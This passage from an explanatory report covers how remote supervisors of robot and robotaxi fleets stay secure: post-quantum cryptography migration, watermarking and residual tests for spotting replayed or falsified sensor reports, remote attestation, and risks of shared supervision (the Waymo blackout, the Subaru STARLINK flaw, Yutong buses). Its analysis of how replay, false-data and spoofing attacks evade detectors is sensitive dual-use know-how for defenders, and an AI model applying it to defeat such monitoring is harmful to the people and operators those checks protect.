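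People who don't know the details therefore can't tell whether a particular robot's link uses an affected algorithm. Operators can still find out which algorithms their machines use and whether they can replace those algorithms. In an announcement on 2 December, the United States National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) asked operators of national security systems to begin with such an inventory. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported the government's call for a faster transition.

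How urgent the change is depends on what a message contains. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years that the migration takes and z the years until somebody can break the present algorithm. The data are at risk if

x + y > z

Video from inside a home might need protection for ten years. If moving to a new encryption algorithm takes three years, the present one has to last at least 13, because an attacker can record video sent just before the move is finished and decrypt it later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. An order to unlock a lid expires within seconds, so for orders the operator only has to finish the move before attackers can break the present algorithm.

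The new algorithms may also need replacing. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack did not affect systems in use. A manufacturer that permanently builds today's best algorithm into a robot could face the same problem again within the robot's lifetime.

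### Changing algorithms remotely

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace algorithms without redesigning a system. The NSA advises buyers to require enough spare processing power and memory for it. The new algorithms need room because their keys and signatures are larger. Suppose a robot and its supervisor each send two certificates and a signature to set up a session. The keys and signatures total about 700 bytes with a common pair of current algorithms and about 22,000 bytes with ML-KEM and ML-DSA at common settings. Sending the larger total takes 0.09 seconds over a 2-megabit link but about 3 seconds over a 57.6-kilobit drone radio. That delay is acceptable once per session, but adding a 2,420-byte signature to every heartbeat would not be.

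The change has to arrive as a software update, which the robot accepts only with a valid signature from the manufacturer. An attacker who can already forge the old signature can send a false update that the robot cannot distinguish from a real one. The manufacturer therefore has to install the new signature check while the old one is still secure, or send someone to update every robot in person.

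Some checks can't be replaced this way. Many machines start from a small program in permanent memory that verifies the rest of the software. The NSA gives particular priority to such hardware roots of trust and to firmware signatures, because operators may be unable to update them after purchase and may have to replace the hardware. A new robot can avoid the problem if its permanent program requires two signatures based on different mathematics, because an attacker would have to break both.

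A safe update also needs a way to restore the old software. The robot can store the new version alongside the old one, restart, and try to connect to the supervisor using the new algorithms. If it can't connect within ten minutes, it returns to the old version. An operator would test the update on a few parked robots first, because an update that cut the link to all of them at once would cause a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

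Robots must eventually stop accepting the old algorithm. Until they do, an attacker may be able to interfere with the setup of a session so that both ends use it, or to install an old software version that still has a valid signature. The two ends can prevent the first attack by authenticating the list of algorithms that each offered, using algorithms that are still secure. To prevent the second, the robot can store the lowest permitted version number in protected memory and raise it once the new software has proved reliable. A robot that was in storage during the change then needs a separate recovery procedure, because the supervisor no longer accepts the only algorithms that robot supports.

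## Detecting false reports sent over a protected link

A valid signature shows that a report came from the robot and was not altered, but not that it is true. If malicious software takes over the program that calculates the robot's position, the robot signs false positions with its genuine key and sends them in the right order and on time. Encryption, authentication and authorisation all work correctly, but the supervisor receives the wrong position.

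Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, point out that credentials distinguish honest parties from attackers on a network, but don't help when the attacker is an authorised party. Their solution is for the supervisor to check whether a robot's reported movements follow physically from the commands it received, as its real movements do.

### How a signed report can be false

| Attack | What is false | Example | What the attacker needs |
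|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor spoofing | The signal that reaches the sensor | A transmitter imitates navigation satellites, and a drone honestly reports a position 300 metres from its true one | A way to influence the sensor from outside |
| False data injection | The values that a compromised sensor or program reports | A robot's position program adds 2 metres to every reading | Access to the sensor or program, and often a model of the machine to keep the values plausible |
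| Replayed measurements | The time of the measurements | A robot reports yesterday's trip down aisle 4 while it drives down aisle 7 | Access and a recording |

In *False data injection attacks in control systems* (2010), Mo and Sinopoli studied an attacker who controls some of a machine's sensors and must carefully design false values to get past a fault detector. A replay attack takes less skill because, according to *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019), it requires no knowledge of how the machine behaves.

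The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant spin until they broke apart. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the alarm software and the control room staff received normal readings.

Message counters do not prevent this kind of replay, because a compromised program can put old measurements into a new message with a new number and a valid signature.

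### The residual test

The basic check uses the residual, which is the measurement the supervisor receives minus the one it predicted from a model of the machine, as in a Kalman filter.

Take a warehouse robot whose speed moves halfway to the commanded speed every second:

x(next) = 0.5x + 0.5u + w

Here x is the robot's speed, u is the commanded speed and w is a random disturbance, for example from an uneven floor, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per second. The robot reports its speed once a second. To keep the example simple, its speed sensor is exact and the network adds no delay.

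If the robot is moving at 80 centimetres per second and the command is 100, the supervisor predicts 90. A report of 91 gives a residual of 1, which is normal, but a report of 97 gives a residual of 7, which would almost never happen by chance.

Smaller errors show up only over several reports. The supervisor therefore squares the last N residuals, divides each by the normal variance σ² and adds them up:

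g = (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_N²) / σ²

If the model is right and the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve, g has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom and an average of N. With 30 reports, g exceeds 59.7 in 0.1 per cent of normal cases, so the supervisor can raise an alarm above that value.

Suppose a compromised sensor adds 2 centimetres per second to every speed it reports. The supervisor predicts each speed from the previous report, which is also false, so half of the error cancels and each residual shifts by 1 centimetre per second. The average of g rises from 30 to 60, and the test detects the fault in nearly half of all 30-second windows.

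### Why replayed measurements pass

Suppose the supervisor always commands 100 centimetres per second. An attacker records the robot's speed on a normal day, then later sends the supervisor that recording while driving the robot into a fire exit.

The recorded speeds obeyed the same equation, with an old command u′ and old disturbances w′. Apart from a possible jump when the recording starts, the residual is therefore

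r = 0.5(u′ − u) + w′

Since the command is always the same, u′ − u is zero and only w′ remains. The old disturbances have the same distribution as the current ones, so the test raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of replayed windows, as in normal operation. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proves that the detection rate also falls to the false-alarm rate in a more general model.

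An exception occurs when the combined calculation of estimates and commands is unstable. Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021) show in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* that a long replay then makes the residual grow until the test detects it. Designers normally avoid this instability, so they cannot count on it for protection.

### Adding a watermark to the command

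In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy now called physical watermarking. The supervisor adds a small, secret random number e to each command, so a command of 100 is sent as u = 100 + e. A genuine report contains the robot's response to e, whereas a recording contains its response to an old number, e′.

Suppose the robot is moving at 100 centimetres per second and the supervisor adds −3, making the command 97. An honest robot slows to about 98.5. If the attacker's recording comes from a moment when the supervisor had added 2, the recording shows about 101, so the residual is 2.5.

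In general, the residual during a replay is

r = b(e′ − e) + w′

where b is 0.5 for this robot. The three random terms are independent, so their variances add up:

σ_w² + 2b²σ_e²

A watermark with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres per second raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 3. The average of g over 30 reports then rises from 30 to 90, and the test detects 92 per cent of replays within one window. The watermark causes no extra false alarms if the model is right, because the supervisor includes the current e in its prediction.

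### Detection speed and control performance

A stronger watermark exposes a replay sooner but makes the robot's speed less steady. The variance of the speed is (σ_w² + b²σ_e²)/(1 − a²), where a = 0.5 is the share of its old speed that the robot keeps each second. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent per window.

| Standard deviation of the watermark | Standard deviation of the speed | Reports needed to detect 90% of replays |
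|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 cm/s | Detection stays at 0.1% |
| 1 cm/s | 1.3 cm/s | About 220 |
| 2 cm/s | 1.6 cm/s | About 29 |
| 4 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s | 7 |

At one report a second, the weakest watermark takes almost four minutes to expose false reports, and the robot could travel more than 200 metres in that time. The strongest takes 7 seconds. A speed variation of 2.6 centimetres per second would hardly matter for a robot carrying boxes, but it might matter for one carrying open containers of liquid.

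The supervisor knows which number it added each time, so it can make better use of a weak watermark by multiplying each residual by that number and averaging the products. The average is close to zero for genuine reports and close to −bσ_e² for a replay. For the weakest watermark in the table, this correlation test needs about 90 reports instead of 220.

*A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) uses a similar correlation to distinguish faults from attacks. A robot with a worn motor may produce large residuals, but its reports, unlike replayed ones, still contain the response to the watermark.

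Designers can also calculate which watermark gives the best detection for a given loss of control performance. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) did this in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) did it in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* for a test that accumulates evidence from one report to the next.

Detection also depends on how often the machine measures. In a simulation of a hovering quadrotor drone, Yaghooti and colleagues got the best detection with a measurement every 0.1 seconds. At much shorter intervals, sensor noise masked the response to the watermark. But a combined measure of position error and motor effort was 38 per cent higher at 0.1 seconds than at 0.01.

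### What dynamic watermarking proves

Instead of replaying old measurements, a malicious sensor could simulate the robot and invent new ones with realistic noise. Satchidanandan and Kumar asked how much any malicious sensor can distort its reports without being detected when the commands carry a watermark.

They write the machine's behaviour as x(next) = ax + b(c + e) + w, where c is the ordinary command and e the watermark. The sensor reports z, which may differ from x. Two tests check the reports:

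- The average of (z(next) − az − bc − be)² must equal σ_w².
- The average of (z(next) − az − bc)² must equal σ_w² + b²σ_e².

Let v be the distortion, the part of the reported change that the model, the commands and the real disturbance do not explain. For an honest sensor, v is always zero. The expression in the first test is (v + w)², so a sensor that passes must satisfy

average of v² + 2 × average of vw = 0

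A sensor sending false reports can achieve this only if its distortion partly cancels the real disturbance w. But it can calculate only the sum be + w from the machine's movement and cannot separate the two terms. If it cancels part of that sum, its distortion becomes correlated with the watermark and it fails the second test. It can pass both tests only if the average of vw is zero, which means the average of v² must also be zero.

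The theorem holds even if every sensor is malicious and the sensors cooperate. If the machine is also stable without control, the mean squared difference between its reported and true states is zero. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The machine is linear, and the tester knows a, b and the variance of the disturbances.
- The disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve. For other distributions, the watermark's effect has to have the same distribution as the disturbances, which raises the standard deviation of the total noise by 41 per cent.
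- The part that drives the motors is honest, and the network is secure and reliable.
- The sensors do not know the watermark's values, although they may know its distribution and the control rule.
- The tests run for an unlimited time.

The last assumption is the most important in practice. An average distortion of zero over unlimited time still permits occasional false reports, and one false report that a crossing is clear may cause an accident. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore recommend repeating the tests over a short moving window, which can detect bursts of false data but no longer gives an absolute guarantee.

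### Model errors and attackers who know the watermark

Real machines rarely match their models exactly. With a heavy load, the example robot might close only 40 per cent of the gap to the commanded speed each second, instead of 50 per cent. If it starts from rest with a commanded speed of 100 centimetres per second, it reaches 40 after one second, while the model predicts 50. That residual of −10 adds 100 to g and triggers an alarm without an attack. A higher threshold would prevent this false alarm but would also let an attacker falsify reports by larger amounts without being detected.

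A better model of the machine helps more. Porter and colleagues extended dynamic watermarking to machines whose behaviour changes over time in a known way, and tested it on a simulated vehicle. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) has the system learn its own model while running, assuming that nobody attacks during the learning phase.

An attacker who can read the watermark can simulate the correct response to it. This is a serious problem for remote supervision because the robot's main computer normally receives the commands, so malicious software that controls that computer can read the watermark even if the link is encrypted. To prevent this, either the supervisor must send the watermark directly to a separate, trusted motor controller, or that controller must generate it. Generating it in the controller also suits a supervisor that sends only occasional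 orders, such as "go to shelf 12", which leave little room for a continuous random signal.

Some false data also preserve the watermark. Weerakkody and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the model can add a carefully shaped error to the true measurements, which still contain the robot's response. Satellite spoofing could also preserve the watermark if it gradually shifts a drone's apparent position while leaving its short movements intact. Dynamic watermarking also cannot detect what Porter and colleagues call zero-dynamics attacks, whose effects on the machine do not appear in its measurements.

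### Tests on a motor and on camera images

Most of the theory concerns a few numbers, such as speed and position. *DynaMark*, a 2025 system that adjusts the watermark's strength as it runs, worked on a physical stepper motor. Its detector identified a replay with certainty within five samples.

Camera images are harder to check because no simple equation predicts them. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, used one neural network to reduce each image to 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers should change after a watermarked command. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that reached for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker sent the controller old camera images.

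| Result in 30 runs each | Without a watermark | With a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected after they began | 0 | 29 |
| False alarms in normal runs | 0 | 6 |

The median delay was 1.23 seconds. In a separate test under attack, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs. It never came that close when the detector could trigger a protective stop, although two of the 30 stops occurred before the attack began.

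The experiment shows that a watermark can expose replayed video, but the method raised a false alarm in one of every five normal runs, which is far too often for a working fleet, where attacks are rare. The method also assumes that the attacker has not altered the measurements from the robot's joints, which the protective stop uses.

### Checks from outside the machine

With an independent sensor, the supervisor doesn't have to trust the machine's own measurements. In a warehouse, the supervisor could compare the position a robot reports with the position measured by a ceiling camera. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7 centimetres. Three standard deviations, or 21 centimetres, would be a reasonable limit on the difference. If the two readings can be up to 0.2 seconds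 apart, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second may travel another 24 centimetres between them, so the limit has to be 45 centimetres. The comparison would then reveal a robot that is in a different aisle from the one it reports, but not one that is 30 centimetres closer to a shelf than it reports.

On a road, the observer also has to know which visible car sent a report. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses small random changes in a car's motion to link its network address to the car in the camera's view.

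Sound can also be evidence of how a robot moved. In *WaveVerif*, Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) used a phone placed 30 centimetres to 1 metre from a small desktop robot arm to record its motors. They cut the recordings into one-second pieces, calculated features such as loudness and the distribution of frequencies, and trained four kinds of classifier to recognise movements along three axes, alone and in combination. The supervisor could compare the recognised movement with the one it had ordered, without using any data from the robot.

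| Test | Accuracy across the four classifiers |
|---|---|
| Single movements, slow and short | 80–85% |
| Single movements, phone at 50 centimetres | 85–92% |
| Single movements, phone at 1 metre | 80–87% |
| Whole tasks: pushing, pulling, packing, and picking and placing | 74–86% |

The average covers large differences between movements. In the slow, short test, a classifier was right at least 96 per cent of the time when it reported a movement along one horizontal axis, but only 54 to 67 per cent of the time when it reported one combination of horizontal and vertical movement. Filtering out background noise did not help.

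At 85 per cent accuracy, checking every second would produce about nine false alarms a minute for a robot that obeys every command. Combining results from several seconds would reduce the number of false alarms, but less for movements that the classifiers regularly confuse. The researchers also tested only one robot, and only with normal movements. The results show that sound contains useful information about what a robot is doing, but not yet that it can be used to detect an attacker. In a busy warehouse, other machines would add noise, and an attacker with a loudspeaker might be able to play back a recording.

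### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation checks the software instead of the movements. It provides signed evidence from protected hardware about which software a machine is running. For a robot, it could work as follows:

1. **Measured start-up.** A small program in permanent memory calculates a hash of the next program before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Each program then does the same for the next one, and the last measures the neural network's file. A protected chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds. Software can add to this value but cannot reset it without a restart, so a malicious program in the chain cannot erase its own trace.
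2. **Fresh challenge.** The supervisor sends a new random number, so the robot cannot reuse an old report.
3. **Signed report.** The chip signs the random number and the combined hash with its private key.
4. **Comparison.** The supervisor checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hash with those of approved software.

If the hash does not match, the supervisor can refuse to give the robot work. The supervisor needs an up-to-date list of accepted hashes, because both the old and the new version are legitimate during a gradual update. Hashing a large neural network slows startup. A network with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, which takes 14 seconds to hash at a gigabyte per second.

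Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, added a protected chip to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that runs ROS 2. The robot had to answer an attestation challenge before it could join the fleet, which delayed its start by 314 milliseconds. This is a small delay for a check that happens once per start. But all four attacks in the experiment targeted the network, so it measured the delay from attestation and not how well attestation detects altered software.

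The same team also watermarked the timing of the commands to detect an intruder who intercepts and changes them. The controller varied the gaps between packets at random, and the robot checked whether the pattern had survived. This check detected all 20 attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 normal tests, although ordinary measurements of packet loss and timing had shown almost no sign of the attacks. But it used a five-second window, whereas a message authentication code would have rejected the first forged command.

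*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes protocols that attest a whole drone swarm together, and *ESAU* (2026) proposes one for networks in which devices publish and subscribe to messages. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) uses "dynamic attestation" to check the messages between a drone and its ground station during a mission. Its tests ran simulated PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots on a single computer. The added delay was small in absolute terms, but a real radio link would be a better test.

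### What attestation leaves open

A valid report shows that the robot started with approved software, but not that the software is still intact. An attacker might exploit a bug an hour later and change the program in memory, while the chip still holds the hashes recorded at startup. Two 2025 papers address parts of this problem. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* deals with the gap between the time of a check and the time of use, and *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* deals with proving that particular software ran. Restarting robots regularly is simpler and removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but it does not fix the bug.

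Approved software can also behave badly without any attack. If a neural network fails to recognise a person lying on the floor, its file still has the correct hash, because the hash identifies the network without testing its behaviour. The hash is also correct if someone tampered with the training data before the operator approved the network. Attestation also cannot detect a spoofed satellite signal, because the approved software processes the signal as its programmers intended.

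Outside observers may be able to check which neural network is controlling a robot without relying on the robot's chip. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes a policy that leaves a watermark in the robot's movements, which an auditor can look for with cameras or motion capture. The watermark, too, would identify the policy without showing that it is safe.

Attestation still helps the operator interpret the physical checks. If a robot's residuals are too large and its attestation fails, the operator should isolate the robot and assume that someone has altered its software. If the attestation succeeds, the large residuals are more likely to come from a damaged sensor, a spoofed signal, an outdated model or a fault in the approved software. Reinstalling the same software would not fix any of these.

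## One supervisor for many machines: overload, common failure and takeover

A company with thousands of robots or cars supervises them remotely through shared servers, staff and credentials, which is much cheaper than building a separate supervisor for each one. But many of the machines may then need help at the same moment, lose contact together or receive the same wrong order.

### Why operators share a supervisor

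In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each week, its cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, so each hour of work supported about 34 rides and 340 miles of driving.

One assistant per car would cost far more. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each round-the-clock post needs at least 4.2 employees. At that rate, 70 posts need about 300 people, and 3,000 posts would need about 12,600.

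Large teams also cope better with chance variation. If each car asked for help once an hour and an assistant took half a minute to answer, 3,000 cars would keep 25 assistants busy on average. The request rate and answer time are invented, because Waymo does not publish the real ones. If requests are independent, a team of about 42 would have enough people 99.9 per cent of the time. If the fleet were split into 30 cities, each with 100 cars and its own team, every team would need five people to reach the same standard, or 150 in total. The shared team can be smaller because a busy moment in one city usually coincides with quiet ones elsewhere.

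That saving disappears when the requests have a common cause. The cars share software, maps and servers, so one fault can disable many of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The Wuhan outage, in which at least 100 robotaxis stopped together, was probably one.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits until someone answers.

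In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the day developed.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, but the cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
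| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, or nearly two per car, for a total of at least 53 hours. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve the other cars.

Waymo cautioned that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights. The total also includes cars that stopped because of congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead, so it is a poor measure of how many cars were waiting for an assistant. It also leaves out waits shorter than two minutes and does not show how long the rest lasted. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), the county transport authority's account of a city hearing in March, Waymo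 declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the transport authority both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

The surge that delayed help for the cars also delayed answers on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The transport authority reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

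### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. The requests had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

By the end of January, Waymo had installed an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information about why the lights are dark and reduces the number of confirmations they need. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also improved its ability to bring in extra staff, but it gave no numbers. It also described a triage system that puts the most important problems first.

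Marking a region saves a lot of work because one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake in that decision also affects hundreds of cars. If staff mark too large an area, a car that cannot see a working traffic light because of glare may too readily treat the light as dark.

### Calculating the response time

A simple calculation shows how quickly a shared team can fall behind. Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues, relates three averages:

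number in the system = rate of passing through × time spent in the system

For example, if two customers a minute enter a shop and each stays for ten minutes, the shop contains 20 customers on average.

In this illustration, each of the 829 cars drives for two minutes, asks for help, waits R minutes for a response and drives on. A full cycle takes 2 + R minutes. Seventy assistants each handle two requests a minute, so together they can answer at most 140. If they are all busy, Little's law gives

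829 = 140 × (2 + R)

R = 829/140 − 2 ≈ 3.9 minutes

About 550 of the cars, or two-thirds, are then waiting at any moment. The driving time and handling rate are invented. The figure of 70 assistants is Waymo's staffing in February 2026, which may differ from its staffing on the night of the power cut.

In normal conditions, each car sends one request per hour, so the fleet of 3,000 sends about 50 requests a minute, little more than a third of what the team can handle. An assistant is nearly always free, and the response takes about half a minute.

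The illustration also leaves out the 2,171 cars in other places. If they continue to send about one request an hour and all cars share one queue, the response time rises to about 5.7 minutes for every car. A routine request from Phoenix would wait as long as one from a dark junction in San Francisco. Separate queues would prevent this but lose some of the savings from sharing.

The real surge was probably smaller than this. At 140 answers a minute, the team would have answered 7,700 requests between 5 pm and 5:55 pm. Waymo reported that its cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals all day and requested confirmation only occasionally. The real team was still overloaded, so it probably answered far fewer than 140 requests a minute, either because fewer assistants were available or because each request took longer.

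### Why average demand is a poor guide

Under the same invented figures for normal demand, if requests were independent, the chance of needing more than 70 assistants at a given moment would be less than one in a trillion. A manager who looked only at this calculation would conclude that the team was much too large.

A power cut makes the cars request help at the same time, so the calculation no longer applies. Answering all 829 cars promptly would require at least 166 assistants for San Francisco alone. But one such hour in a month raises the month's average demand by less than 1 per cent, so it barely changes the figures companies normally use to plan shifts.

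Hiring enough people for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. The same model gives a rough comparison of other ways to shorten the queue.

| Change | Response time | Share of cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 minutes | 66% |
| Twice as many assistants | 1.0 minute | 32% |
| Half of the cars parked out of traffic | 1.0 minute | 32% of the cars still driving |
| Each car drives twice as long between requests | 1.9 minutes | 32% |

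Parking half of the cars, or having them all ask half as often, still leaves about a third of the cars waiting. Doing both removes the queue completely, without extra staff. Waymo's decisions to suspend the service and to reduce confirmations in blackouts therefore make sense together. Time remains a problem, because nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, and a car that staff send home may still have to cross several dark junctions.

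### Crowds and floods

The new measures did not prevent another large stoppage on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a large park, after a fireworks show. Some were stuck for so long that they had to be towed.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area also reported losing mobile phone service, though it is not clear whether the cars lost contact too. Philip Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. More staff would solve the second problem but would not help a car that has lost contact.

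San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for rules on how autonomous vehicles operate during major events and emergencies (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). He wanted companies to prove beforehand that their cars can keep people moving. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A blackout marker does not help with crowds or floods. An alert would be more useful if it responded to any sudden cluster of requests or stationary cars, whatever the cause, and prompted staff to send fewer cars into the area.

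California's new reporting rules will make some of these events easier to study. Companies must report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, and whether several of their cars were involved at once. But they don't have to report a car that waits ten minutes for advice and then continues by itself, so more than 96 per cent of the stops during the power cut would be missing. The Public Utilities Commission separately collects data on such stops, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential and released the December figures voluntarily.

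### When an intruder controls the supervisor

A supervisor controlled by an intruder can do much more harm than one that is overloaded and answers too slowly. The intruder may be an employee, or may have stolen an employee's account or broken into the supervisor's servers. In each case, the false orders carry valid credentials, so they pass the machine's checks of signature, expiry time and permissions.

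The on-board system may still reject false advice, but a false order to stop could halt the whole fleet.

Two cases show how much access a central system can have. Both involve ordinary vehicles with human drivers, not vehicles driven by AI.

The first concerns Subaru's STARLINK service, which lets owners control some functions of their cars over the internet. In November 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and a colleague found a flaw in a website for employees, which Curry described in *Hacking Subaru* in January 2025. The flaw let them take over a staff account with access to nearly every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. Someone with this access could find a car from its licence plate alone, remotely start, stop, lock, unlock or locate it, and see its location history for the past year.

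The researchers tested the access on a friend's car, with her permission. They added themselves as authorised users and unlocked the car, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report, and Curry says nobody had exploited it maliciously.

He had first examined the customer app and found its access checks sound. The weakness was in the employees' system, which gave broad access by design. This differs from the DJI Romo case, in which the server failed to check which vacuums belonged to a customer. Subaru's system could have checked every permission correctly and still carried out the intruder's commands, because the stolen account was authorized to control all the cars.

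### The Norwegian bus tests

Access can also be a concern when nobody has broken in. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, describes its tests of two buses in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. It examined a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere, and published the results in late October 2025.

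Yutong could reach each of its buses directly over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics. This connection also gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. Fortune (2025) went further, writing that the test had shown Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so, and it found that the cameras were not connected to the internet. According to EVMagz, about 850 Yutong buses were operating in Norway.

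According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. This is partly compatible with Ruter's account, because Yutong described how it uses the connection, while Ruter was concerned with what the connection makes possible. An intruder who took over Yutong's servers would not be bound by its update policy. Ruter also reported that experts had found weaknesses, since fixed by the provider, in an update platform used by Yutong and other companies.

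The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so it did not have this risk, but someone has to visit each bus to repair its software. Ruter chose to keep the Yutong connection but limit it. All outside contact with the bus's critical functions passes through one point, where Ruter can cut it off. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect an update before it reaches the bus. These controls would be harder to apply in more automated buses, whose systems are more closely integrated.

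### Limits on a supervisor's power

A limit is useful against a takeover only if the intruder cannot switch it off. If the supervisor's software enforces the limit, whoever controls that software can remove it, so the machine itself or a separate server with different administrators has to enforce it.

Under the principle of least privilege, employees have separate credentials that grant only the access their work requires. An employee who checks battery levels does not need permission to unlock doors, and a team in one city does not need access to cars in another. For trucks, *Heavy Duty Vehicle Cybersecurity Requirements (HD VCR)*, from the American freight industry association NMFTA, tells buyers to confirm that a vendor's software follows this principle by checking its documentation or asking for a demonstration.

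Splitting a fleet among several credentials limits the loss from any one theft but does not necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose each credential has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen per year. If one credential controls 3,000 machines, the company loses control of an average of 30 machines a year. If ten credentials control 300 machines each, the average is still 30 and the chance of at least one theft rises to almost 10 per cent, but a single theft exposes only 300 machines.

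**Approval by two parties.** A dangerous order could require signatures from two people, with the machine checking both. If an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of capturing each account and the two chances are independent, the chance of capturing both is 1 in 10,000. This works only if the accounts are protected in different ways. In Subaru's case, the flaw was in the process for recovering staff accounts, so an intruder could probably have taken over a second approver's account in the same way. A signing key on a separate physical device would have been a better second check.

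Operators can stage a software update by trying it on a few machines first, but the trial group has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If an update makes one machine in 100 fail on its first day, a trial on 30 machines has only a 26 per cent chance of showing a failure that day, compared with 95 per cent for a trial on 300. Staging works less well against a deliberate attack, because malicious software can behave normally until a chosen date.

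A separate server could forward unlock orders to the robots and limit them to ten a minute. An intruder with half an hour of access could then unlock 300 robots instead of 3,000. Individual robots cannot enforce this limit because each receives only its own order and has no information about how many others have received the same one.

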